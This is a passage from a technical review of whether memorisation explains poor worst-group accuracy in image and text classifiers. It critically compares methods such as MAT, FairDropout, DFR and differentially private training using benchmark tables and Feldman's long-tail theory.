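| Waterbirds on water (1,057) | 0.852 | −1.7 | 22% | 37% | 4% |
| Landbirds on water (184) | 0.148 | +1.7 | 4% | 37% | 22% |
| Waterbirds on land (56) | 0.016 | +4.1 | 1% | 13% | 73% |

At the start of MAT, the two groups on each background have equal shares. Their effects on the network's use of the background cancel out, so the shortcut gets no gradient, while all four groups train the network to use the core feature. Late in training, the minority groups have the shares that the majority groups have at the start of ERM. MAT therefore gives the minority much more weight without using group labels in training.

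Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the logits is better than reweighting the examples. In a logistic regression with 100 data points, reweighting changed the path of training but not the solution that it eventually approached, while shifting changed the solution too. But the shift in that experiment grew with the size of the model's weights, whereas the shift in MAT's loss is fixed. If $s$ is a fixed shift in an example's margin, its loss once the margin is large is

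$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(m+s)}\bigr)\approx e^{-s}e^{-m}$$

This is the same as multiplying the example's weight by $e^{-s}$. In a linear model that can fit every training example, MAT without weight decay should therefore reach the same solution as ERM if training runs long enough. Early stopping may be essential to MAT's success.

A model trained with MAT learned the core feature despite the example-specific noise in the artificial data that Bayat and colleagues used to demonstrate the harm from memorisation. In the version of the data with two shortcuts, its accuracy on new examples was nearly perfect for every group.

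The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. Bayat and colleagues ran ERM, GroupDRO and MAT themselves and took the other figures from the original papers. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples. Logit correction shifts the logits as MAT does, but uses a deliberately biased network's predictions instead of held-out predictions. "XRM + GroupDRO" infers groups from the mistakes in XRM's held-out predictions, then runs GroupDRO with those groups.

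| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Logit correction | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% |
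| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM + GroupDRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With group labels for the validation set, MAT did best on every dataset except Waterbirds. Without them, it still did well on the two image datasets, but on CivilComments it scored less than a point above ERM and 4.1 points below XRM with GroupDRO. In this setting MAT also has to infer the validation groups from mistakes on held-out examples, which may work less well for online comments, where the mention of a demographic group only weakly predicts the label.

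The gains over ERM are probably smaller than they look. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with well-tuned ERM and validation labels, only 2.6 points below MAT. ERM's accuracy on CelebA was also 7 points higher without group labels than with them, which is odd. GroupDRO's 86.5% is low compared with the published figure of 91.4% listed in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026). In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% in experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

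MAT also lowers average accuracy on most of these datasets. With validation labels, the average fell from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds, from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA and from 82.4% to 79.4% on MultiNLI.

### FairDropout

Nanfack and Belilovsky take almost the opposite approach. Their method, FairDropout, lets the network memorise, but tries to confine the memorisation to neurons that it will not use at test time. They adapted it from a technique that Maini and colleagues had developed for wrong labels in small networks. FairDropout adds a layer with no parameters of its own, which works as follows:

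1. Choose a fraction $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons to be shared by all examples.
2. Assign each example a fixed random selection of the remaining neurons, a fraction $p_{\text{mem}}$ of them.
3. In training, let each example use the shared neurons and its own selection, and set the rest to zero.
4. At test time, keep only the shared neurons.

If both fractions are 0.2, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 200 shared ones, and each image gets 160 of the other 800. In CelebA, about 32,600 images use each of those 800 neurons, so only its combination of 160 neurons identifies an image. Two images have only about 32 of these neurons in common. A network could use this combination to memorise an image, much as a linear model uses the image's noise vector.

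Nanfack and Belilovsky first tested these settings on CelebA with a ResNet-50. When they kept the assigned neurons during testing, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45%, as it did under ERM. Accuracy on that group was about 80% when they dropped those neurons. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in tuning can't explain the improvement. But, as in their experiment with removing neurons, the network may simply have predicted "blond" more often.

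The main comparison used no group labels in training or validation, and all settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with the ERM figures for CelebA and Waterbirds matched to the correct datasets. MetaShift is a set of photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, and ReSample draws the classes equally often. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, here on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each class.

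| Method | CelebA | MetaShift | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 82.1% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| Mixup | 57.8% | 79.0% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| ReSample | 74.1% | 81.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 67.5% |
| DFR | 73.7% | 81.4% | 89.0% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| FairDropout | 75.6% | 85.9% | 77.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| FairDropout, then DFR | 77.6% | 87.7% | 89.9% | 71.8% | 70.3% |

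FairDropout beat ERM on all five datasets. The printed ERM baselines for CelebA (69.1%) and Waterbirds (57.6%) are swapped, and correcting them changes FairDropout's gains from 6.5 to 18.0 points on CelebA and from 20.2 to 8.7 on Waterbirds. Simpler methods came within about 1.5 points of FairDropout on both datasets, with ReSample reaching 74.1% on CelebA and Mixup 77.5% on Waterbirds. FairDropout's advantage is more convincing on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, where DFR did worse than ERM.

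The results also depend heavily on the settings. With $p_{\text{mem}}$ at 0.1, reducing $p_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.5 to 0.2 raised worst-group accuracy from 56.1% to 71.7% on CelebA and from 63.2% to 66.2% on MIMIC-CXR, where it was still below ERM. Nanfack and Belilovsky considered ranges for ResNet-50 that allow 80 combinations of the two fractions and the layer's position, which gives FairDropout more room for tuning than ERM.

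It isn't clear why FairDropout works. It makes memorising easier, so on Bayat and colleagues' account the shared neurons should learn the shortcut and little else. Perhaps the network already recognises the core feature after pretraining, and the memorised details mainly interfere with using it. The assigned neurons may also act as ordinary dropout, which switches off some neurons at random in training so that the network depends less on particular ones. The comparison doesn't include ordinary dropout, which would test this. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they assumed, but did not show, that the shared neurons memorise less.

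### Fine-tuning against a pruned copy

After their experiments on removing channels, You and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that trains a network to produce similar features without its most important channels:

1. Train a network by ERM for 40 passes through the data.
2. Make a copy and set to zero the 0.01% of its neurons with the largest weights, or the largest gradients on a sample of high-loss images.
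3. Make two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping or rotating it. Give one to the network and the other to the pruned copy.
4. Train the network to make its features for the image similar to the copy's, and different from those of other images.
5. Make a new pruned copy after each pass. After 20 passes, keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

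If $r$ is the network's feature vector for an image, $r_p$ is the pruned copy's and the $r_k$ are the vectors it is compared with, the loss for step 4 is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(r,r_p)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\operatorname{sim}(r,r_k)/\tau)}+\lambda\,\lVert\hat y-y\rVert^2$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The second term is the squared error of the class prediction, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 channels, so pruning 0.01% of them removes two or three.

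The method needs group labels only for the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Network and dataset | ERM | Pruning by gradient | Pruning by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 ± 0.5% | 77.3 ± 4.9% | 80.9 ± 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 ± 1.3% | 57.8 ± 3.6% | 55.6 ± 2.0% |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 52.7 ± 2.8% | 69.6 ± 5.5% | 76.5 ± 5.7% |
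| Vision transformer, CelebA | 47.2 ± 1.6% | 56.7 ± 3.7% | 52.8 ± 1.3% |

You et al. report gains of 9 to 24 points, using whichever pruning rule did better in each row of the results table. Their best result on CelebA, 57.8%, is far below the 90.5% that MAT reached on that dataset with the same access to labels.

You and colleagues take these gains as evidence that memorisation causes poor minority accuracy, but the method changes several things at once. When they used the ordinary classification loss instead of squared error, the ResNet-50's accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.3%, a gain less than half as large. Squared error may help by itself, since it can weaken a linear model's preference for a shortcut. Training on altered images could also help. They don't report a run with an unpruned copy or one with randomly chosen channels removed, so it is unknown how much the pruning contributes.

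One of their comparisons counts against this explanation. If the important channels are those that memorise the minority, gradients from minority images should be the best way to find them. But when they pruned 0.01% of neurons, using gradients from minority images alone gave 74.5%, compared with 76.6% for images chosen from the whole training set. When they pruned 0.02%, the figures were 65.9% and 78.5% respectively.

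Small changes in the settings also had large effects. Starting the fine-tuning after 30 passes instead of 40 reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 65.9%, and starting after 50 reduced it to 73.7%. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 gave an accuracy of 60.0%, below that of ERM. The settings that gave 80.9% did best in every comparison, so some of the reported gain may come from choosing them on this dataset.

### Is lower self-influence the cause?

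Of these three teams, only Bayat and colleagues report how their method affected self-influence. On Waterbirds, MAT gave lower TRAK scores overall than ERM, and its scores for minority and majority groups were about the same. GroupDRO lowered the scores somewhat, mainly for waterbirds on land. The team concludes that memorisation limits accuracy on new minority examples and that reducing it helps.

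But memorisation scores may fall because accuracy has improved. When a network fits all its training images, a group's average score equals its test error, so any method that improves the group's test accuracy while still fitting those images must lower its average score.

MAT could also lower TRAK scores without reducing memorisation. TRAK multiplies an image's leverage by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. In the Waterbirds example, the network needs a margin of 6.3 to give a waterbird on land a probability of 0.9 after the shift. Without the shift, the same margin gives a probability of 0.998, so $1-p$ is about 0.002, compared with 0.1 for the same loss under ERM. If Bayat and colleagues calculated TRAK from the unshifted logits, the score would be more than 50 times smaller for the same leverage, even if the network had memorised the image completely.

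The greatest difficulty is that MAT and GroupDRO also give minority examples more weight. MAT starts from the same kind of held-out prediction as XRM with GroupDRO, but it shifts the logits of individual examples, whereas GroupDRO reweights whole groups. Without group labels, the two approaches had the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and were within a percentage point of each other on CelebA and MultiNLI. MAT's gains therefore don't require anything beyond finding the minority examples and giving them more weight.

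*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed disturbance to each training image after the network has converged. Predictions flip much more often for images that contradict the shortcut, which Kumar attributes to the network having fitted those images individually. Using them to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing used the true group labels. Signs of memorisation were a good guide to which images needed more weight, but the improvement came from the rebalancing.

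### Better accuracy without less memorisation

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether accuracy and memorisation change together. They trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM, GroupDRO and DFR, each on a random half of the data. For DFR, they retrained the last layer on a balanced part of the training set, so that the method used no extra data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each method.

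| Dataset | Method | Training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 50.2% | 34.3% | 15.9 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 93.7% | 78.1% | 15.6 |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 85.8% | 77.7% | 8.1 |
| CelebA | ERM | 62.8% | 42.7% | 20.1 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 91.8% | 86.1% | 5.7 |
| CelebA | DFR | 89.5% | 84.0% | 5.5 |

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO raised worst-group test accuracy by 44 points, more than doubling it, but the gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed. If the same group had the lowest accuracy in both training and testing, its average memorisation score would have stayed at about 0.16. The whole improvement came from the network learning to classify minority images it had previously got wrong even in training. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy rose by 43 points, of which 29 came from better training accuracy and 14 from a smaller gap. Less memorisation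 could therefore account for up to a third of the improvement on CelebA.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw also gave each image a memorisation score, which is the difference between networks trained with and without the image, divided by how much the networks vary. On Waterbirds, the scores were almost the same under DFR as under ERM. GroupDRO raised the scores for the minority groups, whereas Bayat and colleagues found that it lowered self-influence for waterbirds on land.

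The two scores measure different things, so both findings could be correct. Zhang, Pang and Mauw's score rises when a method makes networks more consistent, even if the average difference stays the same. Their estimates may also be rough. They give the number of GroupDRO and DFR networks as 5 in one place and 32 in another, and if they trained only five on random halves, only two or three would have left out any given image. The gap between training and test accuracy is more reliable, and on Waterbirds it supports their conclusion that GroupDRO did not reduce memorisation.

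Retraining only a network's last layer can also improve worst-group accuracy. DFR does this without changing the network's features, and it reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the comparison by Nanfack and Belilovsky. The network must therefore have already learned the core feature. The new last layer may still use memorised features less, because they don't help with the validation images it is trained on, so self-influence may change even though the features don't.

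Gourabathina and colleagues make an even smaller change. Their method, MARLA, keeps the network fixed and adds a correction to its logits:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the feature vector, and $V_k$ contains the $k$ directions in which features vary most when poorly predicted examples have extra weight. MARLA learns only the matrix $A$, using a fifth of the training data that the network has not seen. With no group labels in training or validation, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Like MAT, it puts more weight on examples whose held-out predictions are wrong, but it does not change anything the network has memorised in its features.

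The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* adjusts a trained network's computation at test time, without retraining the network or changing its parameters. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. These gains are about as large as those from the pruned copies, though both approaches leave accuracy well below that of the best methods that use group labels. Evidently, a network can become much more accurate on the minority while everything it memorised is still in its parameters.

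### Limiting self-influence directly

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to penalise self-influence directly to improve subgroup accuracy, or to vary self-influence while keeping each group's weight fixed. Two recent methods are similar. *DiffInf* (2026) trains a small network to predict which face photographs have high self-influence, then uses that network to guide corrections to those images. However, it targets photographs that don't match their labels, not minority groups, and it changes the training data instead of penalising the classifier. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) penalises memorisation during training, but measures it by how well the network can predict random labels, not by self-influence.

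Differential privacy comes closest to a direct limit. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, cuts each example's gradient down to a maximum length and adds random noise, so that no example can have much effect on the trained network. Its privacy budget $\epsilon$ puts a ceiling on every example's memorisation score. Ignoring a very small correction, the ceiling is

$$\frac{e^\epsilon-1}{e^\epsilon+1}$$

This is 0.46 for a budget of 1, 0.76 for 2 and 0.999 for 8.

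Zhang, Pang and Mauw tried privacy budgets from 1 to 128 on CelebA, and accuracy was lowest at 1. Worst-group accuracy improved as they loosened the budget, whereas a tight budget might be expected to help if memorisation were the main cause of poor minority accuracy. They found no such trend on Waterbirds, but they had to train that network from scratch because the usual pretraining images overlap with the dataset and would have invalidated the privacy guarantee.

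This result doesn't rule out memorisation as a cause, because DP-SGD has other effects. Its noise makes everything harder to learn, and clipping large gradients mostly reduces the influence of examples that the network gets wrong, which are mainly minority examples when there is a strong shortcut. Both DP-SGD and MAT limit memorisation, but DP-SGD gives the minority less weight and MAT gives it more, so neither method can separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of this change in weight.

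A clearer test would be to train four sets of networks on Waterbirds, with ordinary or balanced group weights and with or without a limit on memorisation. The limit would have to leave each group's share of the gradient unchanged, for example by rescaling the groups after limiting the gradients at each step. Researchers could then measure memorisation by retraining on random subsets. If the limit raised worst-group accuracy under both sets of weights, memorisation would itself be a cause of the poor accuracy. If only the balanced weights helped, lower self-influence would be a by-product of giving the minority more weight.

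## When memorisation helps rare groups

Preventing memorisation could also make a network less accurate on small groups. Feldman proposed the memorisation score while arguing that a model has to memorise some labels to be as accurate as possible. If a training set contains only one photograph of a rare kind of bird, a model that doesn't fit that photograph will probably get the next bird of that kind wrong too. Bayat and colleagues, by contrast, argue that memorising minority examples stops a model from learning the feature it needs to classify new ones.

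### The cost of not fitting rare examples

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A subpopulation doesn't have to be a category that people would name, but all its members have the same label. The learner has rough information about how subpopulation frequencies are distributed, but not about which subpopulations are common and which are rare. In the simplest version, the members of a subpopulation are identical, so a model that fits one of them labels them all correctly.

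Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ training examples. Its expected frequency is then

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is an average of the frequencies weighted by that chance. A model that gets the example wrong also gets the rest of its subpopulation wrong, which adds $\tau_1$ to its expected test error. Feldman's theorem is therefore

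$$\text{test error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{examples seen once that the model gets wrong})$$

The full version adds similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.

For example, take 50,000 training examples, and suppose half of the rare subpopulations have a frequency of $1/n$ and the other half $1/(100n)$.

| Frequency | Chance of appearing exactly once | Share of the examples seen once |
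|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| $1/(100n)$ | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Nearly all the examples seen once come from the more common kind, so their expected frequency is about $0.974/n$. A model that gets 10,000 of them wrong loses $10{,}000\times 0.974/50{,}000$, or about 19.5 percentage points of test accuracy. It misclassifies every member of the rare subpopulations those examples come from, which make up about a fifth of the data, and does as well as before on the rest.

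This example needs a very long tail. For 10,000 examples to appear exactly once, there must be about 26,500 subpopulations of each kind, making up 53% of the data. Feldman also considers the more standard Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples appear once, and getting one of them wrong adds about $0.47/n$ to the model's error. In a task with ten classes, a model that only guesses the labels of these examples has an error about 7 points above the unavoidable error of about 15%.

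The theorem also quantifies how much accuracy is lost when memorisation is limited. Suppose there are two classes, and the rest of the data gives no clue to the label of an example seen once. A model trained without that example is right about it half the time. If every memorisation score is kept at or below 0.25, a model trained with the example is right at most 75% of the time. It then gets at least 2,500 of the 10,000 examples wrong, which lowers accuracy by about 4.9 points.

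### Outliers and wrong labels

Some examples seen once come from subpopulations so rare that another member will probably never appear. Memorising these outliers is useless, but the model can't distinguish them from useful examples. In one of Feldman's cases, half the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency of $1/n$ and half from subpopulations with a frequency of $1/n^2$. About 73% of the examples seen once are then outliers, but a model that fits only half of its training examples still loses more than 13 points of accuracy. A model given the frequencies could avoid memorising the outliers and lose almost no accuracy.

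The same reasoning applies to labels that may be wrong. If 10% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, the label of an example seen once is right with probability 0.9, and the other label with probability 0.1. Fitting the given label is still the best choice, and its expected benefit is 80% of what it would be without errors. But in a common subpopulation, the model can learn the correct label from other examples, so memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

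The theorem requires subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$ to make up a substantial share of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, gives the example of rare subpopulations making up 5–10% of a dataset. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than $1/n$, Feldman proves that ignoring the examples seen once barely increases error. The theorem also requires the rest of the data to leave the label uncertain.

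The last condition is that fitting one member of a subpopulation helps the model predict new members. This always holds when members are identical, but real photographs never are. Feldman therefore multiplies the loss by a coupling factor between 0 and 1, which measures how closely predictions for new members follow the prediction for the training example. With a coupling of 0.5, the loss in the worked example falls from 19.5 to 9.7 points. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has a coupling of 1 if each subpopulation is a tight cluster. A model that fits a photograph by using the arrangement of leaves behind the bird may have a coupling close to 0.

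The minority groups in the usual benchmarks don't clearly meet these conditions. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, which is 56 times $1/n$, and a model can also learn the waterbird label from more than a thousand images of waterbirds on water. In CelebA, the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence correctly classified 99.9% of the worst group's training examples and 41.1% of its test examples. If that group counts as one subpopulation, its coupling is at most about 0.41. A smaller subpopulation within the group, such as blond men photographed in profile, could still meet all three conditions.

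### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman's theorem assumes that data have a long tail, so Feldman and Zhang tested whether memorised examples matter in real datasets. They removed the examples with high memorisation scores and retrained. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabelled. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are far less varied.

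But removing an image takes away everything the network learns from it, including features it shares with other images. A network trained on the images but unable to memorise them might lose less than 3.4 points, or nothing.

The second test checks the theory more directly. If a memorised image represents a rare subpopulation, it should help the network with one or two similar test images and hardly affect the rest. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

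| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

As the theory predicts, most of these test images depended on a single training image. In most pairs, the training and test images also looked alike. Where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, an artefact of how the data was collected. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs were usually similar images from different sources.

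Feldman and Zhang's pairs for CIFAR-100 contained 964 different training images. Removing these lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, about as much as removing 11,000 images at random. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of this drop is expected, because they chose the training images for their effect on those test images. Still, the result shows that a few memorised images can greatly improve accuracy on a small set of test images.

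The 964 images are only about 5% of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation scores above 0.25. The other 95% may still be useful, because the test set is only a fifth of the size of the training set. If every memorised image came from a subpopulation with a frequency of $1/n$, only about 18% of them would have another member of their subpopulation in the test set. The observed share is a bit under a third of that. So a sizeable minority of the memorised images may be useful in the way Feldman describes, and counting influences below the threshold of 0.15 could raise the share.

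### Penalising memorisation during training

A more direct test is to keep all the examples and make memorising them harder. Becker, Konrad and colleagues did this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each training image a fixed random label and trained an extra output layer, called a head, to predict these labels from the network's final features. The labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the head can succeed only if the features identify individual images. On ImageNet, the head of an ordinary vision transformer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

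To discourage this, they added a penalty to the loss of the layers that produce the features:

$$-\log(1-\hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability that the head gives to the correct random label. (The paper prints the penalty without the minus sign, which would reward the network for making images identifiable.) The head is still trained to predict the random labels, while the rest of the network learns features that make this difficult.

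The effect on test accuracy depended on the data:

| Training data | Effect of the penalty on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rises by 1.5 points to 68.5% |
| ImageNet with 10% of labels wrong | Rises substantially |
| Small fractions of ImageNet | No improvement |
| CIFAR-100 | Falls |
| Yahoo! Answers (text) | No improvement |
| ImageNet-LT, classes with fewer than 80 images | The network no longer learns them |
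| ImageNet-LT, larger classes | Sometimes rises |

ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet with some classes cut to a few training images. The gain on full ImageNet seems to come from lower memorisation. The same penalty brought no improvement when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every pass so that the model could not learn them.

They suggest that the effect depends on how well the training set covers each class. A network that can't memorise has to use features that the images in a class share. With plenty of images, these are features of the whole class, but with too few, they may be accidents of the sample, such as the same kind of background. Preventing memorisation would then push the network towards a spurious feature. The opposite happened in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, where the core feature was easy to learn from the available data.

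Near-duplicates between the training and test sets also help explain the drop on CIFAR-100. There are many of them, so memorising training images improves test accuracy. The penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 that replaced the duplicates with new images.

The ImageNet-LT result may be weaker support for Feldman than it appears, because the network may fail on small classes when the penalty stops it from recognising them at all, rather than because it can't memorise them. A head that detects only an image's class can predict its random label correctly one time in ten if the class has ten images, but only one time in 1,000 if it has 1,000. The penalty is therefore about 100 times larger for recognising the small class, even if the network does so through a feature that all its members share. This experiment also used a penalty ten times as strong as the one that worked best on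 ordinary ImageNet.

It is also unclear how much the penalty reduces memorisation in Feldman's sense. On CIFAR-100, the head's accuracy on each image had a correlation of only 0.08 with the image's memorisation score. The two can differ because a network may have features that single out a typical photograph of a bee, but would still classify it correctly if it had not trained on it.

Penalising only the last of the transformer's 12 layers moved memorisation to earlier layers instead of removing it. Heads attached to layers 10 to 12 became less accurate, but those attached to layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. Layers 10 and 11 also became better than the last layer at classifying test images. Penalising all 12 layers reduced memorisation throughout the network but didn't improve test accuracy. A study of subgroups that measures memorisation only at the last layer could therefore report a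 fall when the memorisation has only moved to other layers.

### Private training and rare examples

Feldman's theory implies that differential privacy lowers accuracy, mainly on rare examples, because it limits memorisation. Feldman cites an earlier comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses why differentially private training is worse for rare examples. In its model, each example combines a signal shared by the whole class with random variation that follows a pattern typical of the class. Suppose every cat in a dataset has the same face but a different coat, and cats' coats vary in different ways from dogs' coats. A network that memorises the coats of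 many cats can then use them to recognise a new cat whose face is hard to see.

How useful this is depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S_k|}\;\lVert A_k^\top A_k\rVert_F}{\sqrt{|S_j|}\;\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F}$$

where $|S_k|$ is the number of training examples in class $k$ and the matrix $A_k$ describes how the random part varies in that class. If two classes are the same size and vary in the same way, the ratio is 1, and memorised details are no guide to the class. If they vary in different directions, the ratio is large, and details from one member help to classify others.

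The clipping and noise in DP-SGD weaken memorised details. The analysis gives one upper limit on test error for all examples and another for long-tailed examples, and the added noise raises the long-tailed limit faster. This suggests that rare examples lose more accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because the actual errors could be well below both limits. The definition of a long-tailed example also biases the analysis towards this conclusion, because it selects the examples that memorisation helps most, those whose random part closely matches what a network stored in ordinary training.

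The experiments are consistent with the theory. On artificial data with a weak signal, an ordinary network still did well when the ratio was high, but a private one did badly at every ratio. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, but private networks were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones.

However, these networks had a privacy budget of 8, which hardly limits memorisation scores, so the damage must come from the clipping and the noise. Because these also make shared features harder to learn, the lack of memorisation may explain only part of the damage.

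### Combining memorised features

Feldman's theorem covers new examples that resemble a memorised one. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge argue that memorisation can also help with examples that don't closely resemble anything in the training set.

Their theory concerns linear regression on data in which each example has a few features, some common and others very rare. Suppose a rare feature appears in only one training example, alongside common features. The rest of the data determines the weights of the common features. If those weights add up to 3 and the target is 5, the rare feature must contribute 2. A model that fits this example exactly learns the correct weight from a single observation. It can then predict correctly for a new example that combines several rare features learned this way, even if no training example contained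 two of them. Any error in the single target carries over to the weight, so the errors add up when an example combines many rare features.

Zhou, Ma and Ge tested this with networks that look at three handwritten digits and predict their sum. They added ten characters from other alphabets, gave each one a value from 0 to 9, and showed each image once in training. The test examples contained two of these characters. The table gives the test loss without weight decay, when the networks memorised the training data, and with heavy weight decay, which prevented memorisation.

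| How the network combines the three images | Memorising | Not memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a separate prediction for each | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped only the networks that processed each image separately. The network that mixed the images from the start fitted its training data just as well, but what it had stored about one character didn't help when that character appeared in a new combination.

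The test used the same ten images as the training set, not new drawings of the characters, so it shows that a network can reuse what it memorised in a new setting, but not that it can recognise a new member of a rare group. Heavy weight decay also changes more than memorisation. Zhou, Ma and Ge add that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or is spuriously correlated with the label or other features.

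### When stored details carry over

Whether memorising an example helps depends on what the network stores and what it would otherwise have learned. For example, a dataset of bird species might contain only one photograph of a shoebill, with a high memorisation score. No other image could teach the network that this bird is called a shoebill. The network will probably recognise the next shoebill if it stores the shape of the enormous bill, but it won't if it stores the pattern of reeds behind the bird.

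The second photograph, from Waterbirds, shows a cormorant in a bamboo forest. The network could learn features from the other waterbirds in the dataset that would let it classify this image correctly. If it instead uses the background as a shortcut and memorises the arrangement of the bamboo to correct its mistake, it fits this image but fails on the next cormorant in a forest.

The earlier cost comparison for linear models shows how similar the members of a group must be for memorisation to help. In that example, the shortcut gives each minority example a margin of −1, and the model adds 2 through the example's noise vector to reach the required margin of 1. Now suppose that the members have some details in common, so that the cosine of the angle between any two of their noise vectors is $\rho$ instead of 0. If the training set has $k$ members and the model doesn't use the core feature,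 the margin of a new member is

$$\frac{2k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}-1$$

This is positive only if $\rho$ is greater than $1/(k+1)$. No shortcut lowers the shoebill's margin, so the model only has to raise it from 0 to 1. A new shoebill then gets a margin of $\rho$, which is positive if the two birds have anything in common.

| Similarity $\rho$ | No shortcut, 1 training example | Opposing shortcut, 1 example | Opposing shortcut, 10 examples | Opposing shortcut, 56 examples |
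|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A slight resemblance is therefore enough to make memorisation useful for a rare species, but not for a small group that the shortcut misclassifies. If such a group has 56 members and a similarity of 0.1, new members get a positive margin. But any one of the 56 would still have a margin of 0.72 if it were left out of training, so its memorisation score would be 0. The model has in effect learned a pattern that the group shares. If the members of such a group have high scores, the details the model stored about them probably differ too much to help with new members.

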